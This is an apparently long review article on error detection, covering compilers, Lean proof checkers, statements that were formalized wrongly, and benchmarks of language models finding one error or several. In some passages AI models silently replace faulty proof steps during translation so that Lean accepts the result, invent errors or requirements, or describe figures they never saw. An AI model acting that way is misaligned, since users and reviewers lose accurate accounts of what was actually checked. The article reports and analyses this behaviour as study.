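A compiler that continues after an error may report faults that don't exist. After a missing bracket, it has to guess where the next complete instruction begins, and a wrong guess can make correct code look faulty. Or suppose a C programmer creates a variable called "averge" and then uses "average" on ten later lines. Those lines are correct, but the compiler has no record of the name "average", so it could report ten errors, none of them on the line with the mistake. Correcting the spelling of "averge" would remove all ten. GCC, a widely used compiler, limits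 such cascades by reporting an unknown name only once in each function.

Stopping at the first error prevents these false alarms but leaves later errors unreported. Clang, another common compiler, normally stops after 20 errors, so its first pass over a file with 50 genuine errors could report at most 40% of them.

Programmers deal with both problems by repairing the first error or two and compiling again. Missing many errors in one pass matters little when another pass takes seconds and each repair exposes hidden errors. A program that compiles without errors has none of the kinds the compiler always rejects, however many it had at the start, but it can still contain other mistakes, such as dividing by 11 instead of 12.

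### Checking every step of a proof

Proof checkers give a similar assurance about mathematical reasoning. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code, and a small part of the program called the kernel checks each step. A user can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but Lean records that the proof is incomplete. If the kernel accepts a proof with no such gaps and no extra assumptions, every formal step is valid. Two invalid steps can't cancel out, because the kernel checks every step and not just the conclusion. The error messages for a failed proof may be as incomplete as a compiler's, but the proof doesn't pass until someone has repaired every invalid step.

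The kernel is also a program and can have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two checkers had different bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but Kumar had used a week-old version. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the kernel bug.

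In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case of an independent checker catching a false proof that a kernel had accepted. But such checkers have had few opportunities. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people found very few bugs that let Lean's kernel accept a false proof for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026 and caused a short spike. The Collatz case supports using several checkers, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each checker and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

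Breitner then supervised the AI model Claude in building con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. Bugs in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that the same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

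In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the proof checkers nanoda and con-leche accepted the whole proof. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the code compiled, that several checkers accepted it, and that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Computers did all of these checks, but people had to judge whether the statement in Mathlib was the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already examined that statement.

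### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof can be valid even if it proves the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for readers new to Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least three. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that says only "natural numbers" is false, because a, b and c could all be zero. Lean accepts this version as a properly written statement, but nobody could prove it, so trying to prove it would expose the mistake.

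A statement that is too weak is harder to notice because it can be proved. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the rule that the square root of ab is never greater than the average of a and b, for non-negative a and b. A program translating the rule into Lean might require both numbers to be at least one. The proof would then pass, but the theorem would not cover 0.5 and 2.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a subtler mismatch in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. A critic pointed out that the intended claim needs one constant c for all packings, but the proof allowed a different c for each. Kallel and El Louadi also warn about statements that cover too narrow a class of objects, replace the original question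 with a more convenient one, or rely on newly written definitions.

Their list also includes a doubtful category, based on a dispute over a proof that OpenAI released in August 2026. Critics questioned whether the groups constructed in the proof met a required condition. Kallel and El Louadi say the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the accepted proof settles whether the groups meet it, and only the other definitions are open to question.

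### How much people still have to read

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much there was to read in ten results that OpenAI released together that month. The proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people needed to check totaled 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to one. The statement in the disputed case was 223 lines long.

Those few pages were difficult, though. The statements used 218 definitions written for the release, often in place of Mathlib versions that experts had already checked. One statement about the difficulty of a computing problem needed 40 definitions, including its own model of a computer. A reader has to know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to judge whether each definition has its usual meaning. OpenAI's records listed the whole release as reviewed by AI agents, but that doesn't prove that no person read the statements.

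The amount of reading varies greatly with how much Mathlib already contains:

| Formal proof | What people must check beyond Mathlib | Size of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing, because the statement is in Mathlib | 17 million lines |
| Carleson's theorem | 170 lines | More than 100 times as long |
| Ten OpenAI results | 55.6 kilobytes, with 218 definitions | 20.6 megabytes |
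| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | Over 250,000 lines imported by the statement alone |

*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) made its main statements easier to check by putting them and every definition they needed into one file. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is at the other extreme. As of November 2026, Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that they are right is that the AI company Axiom's system proved the theorem. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove, but the proof doesn't rule out errors that leave the theorem true.

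People can skip reading the proofs of intermediate results. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that a strange or trivial intermediate result does no harm if the kernel accepts the complete proof and the final statement is right. But progress reports often count intermediate results. In a project on faster multiplication, the two researchers found that contributors had proved 87.9% of 289 listed entries. Five of the project's ten main goals were also marked "proved", but only three of those proofs established the full claim, while the other two covered particular numerical cases.

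OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code in October 2026. Xena estimates that the code for 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

Language models can compare statements with their formal versions, but they make mistakes. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, a system that matches the results in a paper to Lean code. Mickus and Petkevičius report that in LeanTrail's evaluation, 17.9% of the results Gemini 3.8 Flash judged fully formalized had only a weakened version in the code. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors, but it recognized only 52.4% of the formalized results.

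Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully settle whether a proof answers the original question. A mechanical comparison needs a formal version of that question, and somebody has to judge whether the formal version is right. But people don't have to repeat that judgment for every proof. Once experts have agreed on a formal statement, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis, a program can compare any number of later proofs with it.

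### Errors that disappear in translation

Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may contain errors that Lean never checks. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for a Lean version of the argument, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result.

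This can happen because the translating program usually keeps revising until Lean accepts the code. If a written step is wrong, the program has to replace it to succeed, and Lean checks only the replacement. The program removes the defect from the formal version without reporting it, so Lean's acceptance is not evidence about the original text.

Bastounis and colleagues also examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger estimate would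 have to check the paper's argument.

They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That rules out a method that works for all texts, but it's still possible to compare one paper carefully with its code. The comparison would be easier if translation programs listed every step they changed, because they would then report the defects they now repair silently.

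## Language models given one error or several

Unlike a compiler, a language model has no fixed rule for when its list of errors is complete. It writes its report one word at a time, and each word can depend on what it has already written, so reporting one error could affect whether it reports another. Several research groups have compared models' scores on material with one error and with several. Scores are usually lower with several errors, sometimes by more than half, but most of these tests changed something else along with the number of errors, and some used a measure that would fall even if the models were just as good at finding each error.

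### Scores that require every bug

*Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSDBench, a collection of 1,117 faulty data-analysis programs. One bug appears in 741 of them, and the other 376 have two to nine bugs, with an average of 2.87. The researchers made the multi-bug programs by combining bugs they had already recorded individually. Each model had to read a program, without running it, and identify the line that caused each failure.

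GPT-4o named the line that caused the error in 39.0% of the single-bug cases but only 20.3% of the multi-bug cases. How to interpret this gap depends on the scoring rule, which the paper doesn't state exactly, but credit almost certainly required finding every bug in a program. In a smaller test with 40 multi-bug programs, every score is a multiple of 2.5%, or one program in 40, so each program counts once however many bugs it has. The paper also describes failure as not identifying the correct set of errors. Its scores drop sharply beyond three bugs, whereas extra bugs should have made credit easier to earn if finding any one had been enough.

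A model that finds each bug 39% of the time, independently of the others, would find both bugs in 15% of programs with two bugs and all three in 6% of programs with three. For DSDBench's mix of programs, it would be expected to find every bug in 7% to 15% of them, and GPT-4o exceeded that range.

| Model | One bug | Several bugs | Expected for two bugs | Expected for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
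| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 20.3% | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 11.2% | 16% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7% | 12.3% | 19% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.3% | 15.1% | 23% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.6% | 21.4% | 17% | 7% |
| o1-mini (smaller test) | 43.8% | 35.0% | 19% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller test) | 49.0% | 32.5% | 24% | 12% |

None of these models did worse than we would expect if they found each bug independently. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell from 42.5% to zero, which looks more like a failure to follow the required format than an inability to find bugs. The two reasoning models at the bottom of the table, which work through a problem at length before answering, did far better than expected, although 40 programs is a small sample.

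The results don't rule out interference either. Some programs are easier to read than others, so a model that finds one bug in a program is more likely to find the rest. This raises the rate of finding every bug above the product of the chances of finding each one, and could hide a drop in recall. The prompts also differed, since the one for single-bug programs said there was exactly one error and the other said there were two or more.

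An older test of repairs shows the same pattern. In *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) asked models to fix short programs and counted a repair as successful only if the program then passed every test. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 repaired about 80% of programs with one bug, across 15 kinds of bug. It repaired 70.7% of programs with two bugs, 58.9% with three and 55.9% with four. If its chance of fixing each bug were an independent 80%, it would have repaired 64%, 51% and 41% of these programs, so it again did better than expected. Three experienced programmers repaired 11 of 12 programs with two bugs, nine of 12 with three and eight of 12 with four, close to what their single-bug results predict.

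### One to nine planted weaknesses

In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test by reporting recall for each error and deliberately varying the number of errors. They started with real source files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then rewrote each file to contain one, three, five or nine security weaknesses from a standard list of 25 types. The five models tested had to name every type present. The table shows recall for two of them.

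| Model and language | 1 weakness | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, C++ | 82% | 44% | 37% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, JavaScript | 93% | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, C | 90% | 53% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini, C++ | 80% | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini, JavaScript | 95% | 55% | 39% | 27% |
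| GPT-4o-mini, Python | 55% | 38% | 48% | 50% |

In three of the four languages, recall falls far more than it did in any of the experiments on people. Multiplying probabilities can't explain this, because the measure is average recall, not the all-found rate. Pushkar and colleagues suggest that the models report a few weaknesses and then give up, though the models did not stop at a fixed number. In C, Llama named an average of 0.9 weaknesses when there was one, 1.9 when there were three, 2.7 when there were five and 4.2 when there were nine.

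A simpler explanation is that Qwen never added some of the weaknesses. Adding nine to a file without breaking it is much harder than adding one, and the paper reports no check that Qwen succeeded. If Qwen added only five of the nine, a perfect verifier would score 56%. The results for whole files are consistent with this. If Llama had found each weakness independently with 46% recall, it would have found all nine in about one file in 1,000, but it did so in 5% of the C files. Its misses were concentrated in particular files, as they would be if Qwen had followed the instructions fully in some files and hardly at all in others. They could also be concentrated because some files were harder to read.

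The kinds of weakness also changed with their number. A file with one weakness needs only the type that suits it best, while a file with nine needs eight more, which may be less natural and harder to recognize. The Python results are also a problem for any general account of interference, because Llama's recall in Python files was higher with nine weaknesses than with one.

Other details also call for caution. Precision is at or near 100% in almost every row, which would be remarkable for models choosing from 25 types of weakness in ordinary code that nobody had checked for existing ones. For another model, Mistral-Small-3.2, all the Python figures are identical to those for C, presumably because of a copying mistake. The experiment's design is suitable, but until somebody confirms what each file contains, the size of the fall is weak evidence about how the models search.

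### Language errors and factual errors in the same paragraph

A reader who corrects a misspelled word might still leave in a factual error, such as a wrong date. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese paragraphs about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. The paragraphs contained linguistic errors (in words, grammar or punctuation), a factual error, both or neither. The researchers planted at most one factual error per paragraph and about one linguistic error per 150 characters. Paragraphs averaged 466 characters.

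Models that relied on memory alone missed most of the factual errors, so the most useful results are for a method that included a web search. The model wrote up to three queries, read the search results and made all its corrections in one step. The first three columns show the share of errors that four large models corrected. The last column shows the share of all factual errors that they detected, whether or not the paragraph also had linguistic errors.

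| Model | Linguistic errors only | Factual error only | Both kinds | All factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.6% | 70.5% | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 71.6% | 77.7% | 66.4% | 72.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 66.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 65.8% |

All four models had lower recall in mixed paragraphs than in paragraphs with either kind of error alone. Combining the two kinds of error can't fully explain this, because that alone would produce a recall between the two. Mixed paragraphs needed 0.72 corrections per 100 characters and linguistic-only paragraphs needed 0.47, so roughly a third of the corrections needed in mixed paragraphs were probably factual. With that mix, GLM-4.7's expected recall is about 74%. Its actual recall was 66.4%, which leaves about seven points unexplained.

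The last column helps to divide the seven points between factual and linguistic errors. GLM-4.7 detected 72.0% of all factual errors. It corrected 77.7% of those that were alone in a paragraph, so it must have detected at least that many of them and fewer than 72.0% of those in mixed paragraphs. Assuming that at least half of all factual errors were in mixed paragraphs, the largest group, missed factual errors account for roughly two to four of the seven points. Linguistic errors must account for the rest. They may have been harder to find alongside other errors, or the mixed paragraphs may have had more grammar errors, of which GLM-4.7 detected only 53%, and fewer word errors, of which it detected 76%.

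Kai and colleagues describe a masking effect, in which a model corrects a surface error but overlooks a deeper one. In one medical note, the Chinese word for urethritis was mistyped, but the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. Models often corrected the typing error and left the wrong diagnosis. The equivalent in the swimming-pool report would be a sentence saying that the pool "opend in 1974", when it opened in 1947. Correcting "opend" removes the most obvious sign that something is wrong with the sentence, but the year is still wrong.

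The researchers don't report how often spelling mistakes hid factual errors. If this were common, correcting the language before checking the facts should reveal more factual errors. When the researchers tried this, the share of factual errors detected rose by 1.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 2.7 for Kimi, but fell by 1.1 for GLM and 1.6 for Qwen. Such masking is therefore probably uncommon, though the extra step also introduced needless changes that could have cancelled out a benefit.

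CLFEC provides better evidence of interference than the bug collections, because recall in mixed paragraphs was lower than expected from recall on each kind of error alone. The gap ranged from about two points for Kimi to about eight for DeepSeek. However, the mixed paragraphs had more errors and were different texts from the others, and harder texts could explain some or all of the gap.

### More false alarms in clean text

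In the same experiment, precision rose with error density. GLM-4.7 with search had a precision of 53% on paragraphs with only a factual error, 64% on those with only linguistic errors and 72% on mixed ones. Under the earlier probability model, precision would rise with error density even if the rate of false alarms were constant.

But false alarms also became rarer. Multiplying GLM's number of edits by the share that were wrong gives about 0.2 wrong edits per 100 characters in mixed paragraphs and 0.3 in those with only a factual error. In error-free paragraphs, where every edit is wrong, it made 0.43, or about two per paragraph. DeepSeek also made roughly half as many wrong edits in mixed paragraphs as in error-free ones, while Qwen made about as many in both.

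Kai and colleagues found that models given clean text often changed its style, with vague justifications such as "more formal". They suggest that the models look for something to change because the task is to correct errors. GLM's correction rates fit this explanation. It made 0.43 corrections per 100 characters in error-free paragraphs, which needed none, and 0.72 in mixed paragraphs, which needed 0.72. A model that makes a similar number of changes to every text will have many false alarms when there are few errors and low recall when there are many.

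### Telling a model how many errors to find

The prompt can set that number directly, as Yang (a different researcher from the one behind DSDBench) showed in 2026 with a test called ErrorBench. The test has 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, and each passage contains three to seven grammatical errors. Six models checked every passage under five prompts. One prompt was a question about whether there were any errors, one included a statement that there were some, and the other three included an exact number, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

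The high stated total was four more than the low one. The passage stayed the same, so a model that ignored the total would have reported the same errors both times.

| Model | Change in errors reported when the stated number rose by four | Average excess or shortfall when the prompt gave no number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.7 | 1.2 too many |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.3 | 7.3 too many |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.6 | 0.2 too many |
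| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.5 | 2.9 too many |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.2 | 2.1 too few |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | 2.8 too few |

The GPT and Claude models reported exactly the high number of errors in at least 93% of passages. The Gemini models never did, but they reported too few errors under every prompt, so this may reflect a general tendency to underreport errors rather than a specific resistance to suggestion.

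Telling the models the correct number of errors barely helped them locate the errors. On 83 of the passages, Yang also asked for a corrected text and compared each change with those of human annotators. Stating the true number raised the score for matching totals by an average of 0.22 on a scale from zero to one, compared with the prompt that gave no information, but the score for making the right corrections rose by only 0.04.

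When the prompt understates the number of errors, models leave some out. Claude Haiku reported 11 errors in a passage with four annotated ones, but only two, both real, when the prompt said there were two. All six models did better with the low number than with the high one on a score that gives precision more weight than recall, which suggests that they dropped their weaker reports first. A high number led them to add doubtful or invented errors, as when GPT-4o reported five that didn't exist.

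A model that stops at an expected count will miss a larger share of the errors in a document with many, even if each error is as easy to recognize as it would be alone. If the expected count is about three and the model lists the three most obvious errors, its recall can't exceed 60% on a document with five errors or 30% on one with ten. This resembles early stopping in people who search images, but it may be easier to fix in models because a different prompt can change the expected count. Removing the number from the prompt doesn't remove every expectation, though. With no number given, GPT-5.4 reported about 12 errors per passage and Gemini 3.1 Pro about two, in passages that averaged five.

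ErrorBench changed the stated number of errors but not the actual number, so it does not show that models expect a fixed number of errors when the prompt doesn't state one. It does show that any comparison between one error and several must use the same prompt for both. An example answer with spaces for two errors could have an effect similar to stating a number. DSDBench's prompt for programs with several bugs had such an example, followed by an instruction to continue for all the errors found.

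### Tests of newer models

Subsequent search misses in people suggest that a conspicuous error should make a less obvious one nearby harder for a model to find. Data from Zubeldia and colleagues could be used to test this for models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each copy of a paper in their study had up to four planted errors of different types, and the severity of each error varied between copies. For every type, the AI reviewers detected "blatant" errors more often than "clear" ones, so the blatant errors were more conspicuous, as the test requires.

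When a neighboring error was blatant instead of clear, detection of the other errors was 4.9 percentage points lower. The interval ran from a drop of 11.8 points to a rise of 1.2, so the result could be due to chance, but it is also compatible with a drop as large as the ten-point one in the experiment with faces hidden in forests. This comparison is a weaker test than that experiment because the neighboring error was present in both conditions and only its severity changed. An effect that depends on whether there is another error at all could have gone undetected.

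The most recent comparison of one error with several is by Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*. They took 60 papers on machine learning and related fields and, in one version of each, changed a single number in the text so that it contradicted the rest of the paper. In another version, they changed five numbers in the same way. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reviewed each version in a fresh session and scored it out of 100.

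When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. This is a poor measure of recall, because a review with only a 37% chance of quoting each number, independently of the others, would quote at least one 90% of the time. About one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers also quoted one of the same values by coincidence. The scores are no more informative, since five wrong numbers lowered them by less than 3.5 points and one wrong number hardly affected them.

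If the number changed in the first version was also among the five changed in the other, someone could learn more by counting how often the reviews of each version quoted that number. This would be close to the two-copy design, but the models were writing general reviews and nobody had asked them to list every error. They might have detected all five wrong numbers and given two as examples.

Other recent tests keep the number of errors constant; Litvak, for example, planted ten in every paper. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to measure how often a current model finds the same error alone and among others, with the text and prompt otherwise unchanged. The tests in which recall fell most used models from 2024 and 2025, and changed the errors or the texts along with the number of errors.

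### An experiment that could settle the question

The necessary experiment is simple but requires six copies of each document. Researchers would start with documents that experts had already checked, so that a copy with one planted error didn't contain several others. They would plant five errors in one copy, confirm that each was a real error, and then make five more copies, each with only one of the errors. They could then compare each error in the same sentence, alone and with the other four.

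Detecting a fall in recall from 60% to 50% would take about 400 comparisons, or 80 documents with 480 copies. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 comparisons. These are the usual sample sizes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the same error across copies should reduce the number needed, but errors in the same document may not be independent, which would increase it. Zubeldia and colleagues have released their 357 planted errors, so another group could make the single-error copies without planting new errors. Each reviewer would have to read 357 copies, instead of the 90 with planted errors in the original study.

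Every copy should come with the same request to list all errors. The request shouldn't suggest how many to expect, whether by stating a number, limiting the length of the answer or giving an example. Since a model's answers vary, it should check each copy several times in separate sessions. The main result would be the share of sessions in which the model found each error, both when it was the only error in the document and when the others were also there.

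A few additions would help explain any difference:

- An unaltered copy would measure false alarms. If recall and false alarms both fell as errors were added, the model might be reporting less readily, not noticing less.
- Copies with two and ten errors would show whether the number of reports levels off. A model that reported about four errors whether there were five or ten would probably be stopping at an expected count.
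- Making the other errors obvious in some copies and subtle in others would test for subsequent search misses. Putting some of them in the same phrase as the target would separate these from masking.
- After each report, the researchers could show the model the sentence with a missed error and ask whether it was correct. If the model then identified the error, it had been able to recognize it but had not searched thoroughly or had left it out of the report.

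Recall might also rise as errors are added, as it did between the lowest and highest densities in Ahr's proofreading experiment. Several errors could make a model more likely to flag others in the same document. In that case, tests with many planted errors per document would overstate how well the model finds a single error in an otherwise good document.

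## What a single automated pass finds and misses

Language models miss many errors when they read a long document once, whether or not the errors interfere with one another. In tests on papers and reports published in 2025 and 2026, even the best models missed between a third and three quarters of the planted errors. Yet in late 2026, models reviewing short programs missed almost none. This is partly because the models were newer, but models of the same generation still missed most of the known bugs when they searched whole codebases. How many errors a model misses also depends on how much it has to read and on what counts as finding an error.

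### Four tests on long documents

In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), Lovering, Ebner and colleagues had financial experts plant one inconsistency in each of 500 documents, mostly financial and economic reports. In one, a table gave a school district's total enrollment as 5,155, although its rows added up to 5,208. Eleven models read 375 of the documents and listed the inconsistencies they found. GPT-5 did best, finding 64% of the planted ones.

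GPT-5 listed about three inconsistencies per document, so counting only the planted one as correct would put its precision at 20%. But experts examined a sample of the other inconsistencies it listed and judged just over half of them real, which raises its precision to roughly 60%. These judgments were difficult, and the experts at first agreed on only 59% of the sample and settled the rest by discussion.

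*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested errors that were meant to be more serious. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote passages in machine-learning papers to produce 713 altered copies, each with an error that undermined a central claim. Five models read the copies and listed up to ten suspect passages in each, starting with the most important. GPT-5 again did best, but its list included a passage affected by the error in only 39% of the copies, and its first choice was right in 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 20% of the errors, partly because it typically listed four passages while GPT-5 listed nine.

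These scores are low partly by design. Before the test, Xi and colleagues asked the model that had written each error to find it in a fresh session, and discarded the error if the model found it. At this stage, GPT-5 found 726 (53%) of the 1,358 errors it had written.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 Chinese financial documents. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, found 79% of general errors, such as impossible dates. It found 52% of errors that required financial knowledge to spot and 57% of those that required reasoning, such as contradictions between paragraphs. Human readers found fewer (between 44% and 61%, depending on the kind), but more than 80% of their reports were correct, compared with 28% to 43% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the errors and helped screen them.

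*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* has the lowest scores. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, found 12% of the 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when also told to verify the paper's claims.

| Test | Planted errors per document | Best model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovering and colleagues | 1 | GPT-5 | 64% | Roughly 60% |
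| Xi and colleagues | 1 | GPT-5 | 39% | Not given |
| He and colleagues | About 4 | GPT-4o | 52–79%, depending on the kind of error | 28–43% |
| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | 2 or 3 | Pixtral-Large | 25%, when told to verify | Not given |

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-5.5 caught 71% of the errors in Litvak's test, for example, though those errors may have been easier to catch.

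### Errors that leave nothing to point at

If the swimming-pool report didn't mention that the survey covered only people leaving the pool, no sentence in it would look wrong, so a reader would have to notice that something was missing.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared omissions with other errors. Each of 800 people read a model's explanation of a moral judgment about an illustrated scenario and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out a necessary step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the 39% were probably guesses.

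Six models all had difficulty detecting omissions. They found only 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the inventions. In a further test, Park and colleagues repeated each check five times, and 58% of the omissions went undetected every time.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When asked a general question about errors, the model found 31% of the omissions. A prompt that listed the possible kinds of error raised this to 79%, while false alarms on sound explanations stayed at 20%. A prompt specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%, probably because every explanation leaves something out and a model that looks for gaps will find some that don't matter.

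These explanations were short, and some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. But in Litvak's test, which used full papers, the errors that every system missed were also omissions.

### Facts that lie far apart

The pool report gives its running costs in the text and in a table on the same page. In a bond prospectus, two conflicting figures could be a hundred pages apart, with thousands of other figures between them.

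GPT-5 found 87% of the planted inconsistencies in labor statistics reports, which averaged 10,000 tokens, but only 43% of those in municipal bond disclosures, which averaged 123,000. After adjusting for document type and kind of inconsistency, Lovering and colleagues estimated that the detection rate of the two best models fell by 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens. The models had not run out of space for their answers. Some very long documents were cut off at the end to fit, but this almost never removed the evidence for the planted inconsistency.

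The estimate is still only a correlation. Long documents may contain harder inconsistencies, and nobody tested the same inconsistency in both a short and a long version of a document, or with the two conflicting facts moved further apart.

How many facts a reader has to combine may matter as much as how far apart they are. The planted inconsistencies involved about five passages or figures on average. Lovering and colleagues also tested the models on 45 financial reports with errors that analysts had found in ordinary work, mostly wrong sums in long tables. Those errors involved an average of 19 passages or figures, and no model found more than 11% of them.

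Models may also attend less to the middle of a long document, but these tests cannot confirm it. The evidence for the financial experts' planted inconsistencies was, on average, 30% of the way through the document, and the experts did not vary its position systematically. A proper test would put the same error near the beginning of one copy of a document, the middle of another and the end of a third.

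### Reviewing a paper and checking it

Someone asked to review a paper has to summarize its strengths and weaknesses, judge importance and give a score, as well as list errors. They can write a plausible review without comparing any numbers.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a one-sentence instruction raised detection from 12% to 22%. The instruction was to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and descriptions of figures with the figures themselves. Part of the gain may have come from naming the kinds of error to look for. According to Xi and colleagues, an earlier study of 13 papers with planted errors also found that GPT-4 did poorly when asked for a general review and better when asked to find errors.

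When the models received the figures as well as the text, detection under the ordinary prompt fell from 11% to 6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 18% to 14% for Pixtral-Large, while the scores they gave the papers rose. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had never seen. The newest models may not have this problem, but a detailed review is poor evidence that a model has checked the paper's details.

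### Small programs and large codebases

Tests of code reviewers from October and November 2026 seem to contradict one another. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 short hardware designs written in Verilog, each between 6 and 134 lines long. Each design had a correct version and a faulty one, and a model saw one version at a time and judged whether it met the specification. Eleven of the 12 models accepted no more than 3.5% of the faulty versions, but the share of correct versions they rejected ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1.

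A low miss rate is not much of an achievement for a model that rejects most designs. Some models misapplied the rules of Verilog, and others invented requirements that weren't in the specification. A model could also reject a faulty design for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but identified the real fault in only 41%.

Some models also seemed to commit to a verdict too early. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason second, and in 15 answers the explanation ended by contradicting the verdict. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs.

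In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found similarly few misses when six models reviewed short Python and Java programs. The models accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. They also appeared to reject 11% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 16% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. But 79 of the 424 programs labeled correct had real defects, and correcting the labels lowered the false rejection rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. The true rates could be slightly higher, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

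Models do much worse when they have to find one particular flaw in a large change. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 past changes to widely used software, such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of these changes had introduced a security vulnerability. A change could include up to 30 files and 2,000 lines, and the flaw could depend on code outside the change. The weakest model found 32.5% of the vulnerabilities and the strongest found 78.1%.

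A finding counted only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in the file that contained the flaw but had described a different fault. Similarly, the radiologists had looked at most of the abnormalities they missed. If a model explained half of the vulnerabilities correctly and 68% of its misses were of this kind, a looser scoring rule that counted any report in the right file would raise its recall from 50% to 84%.

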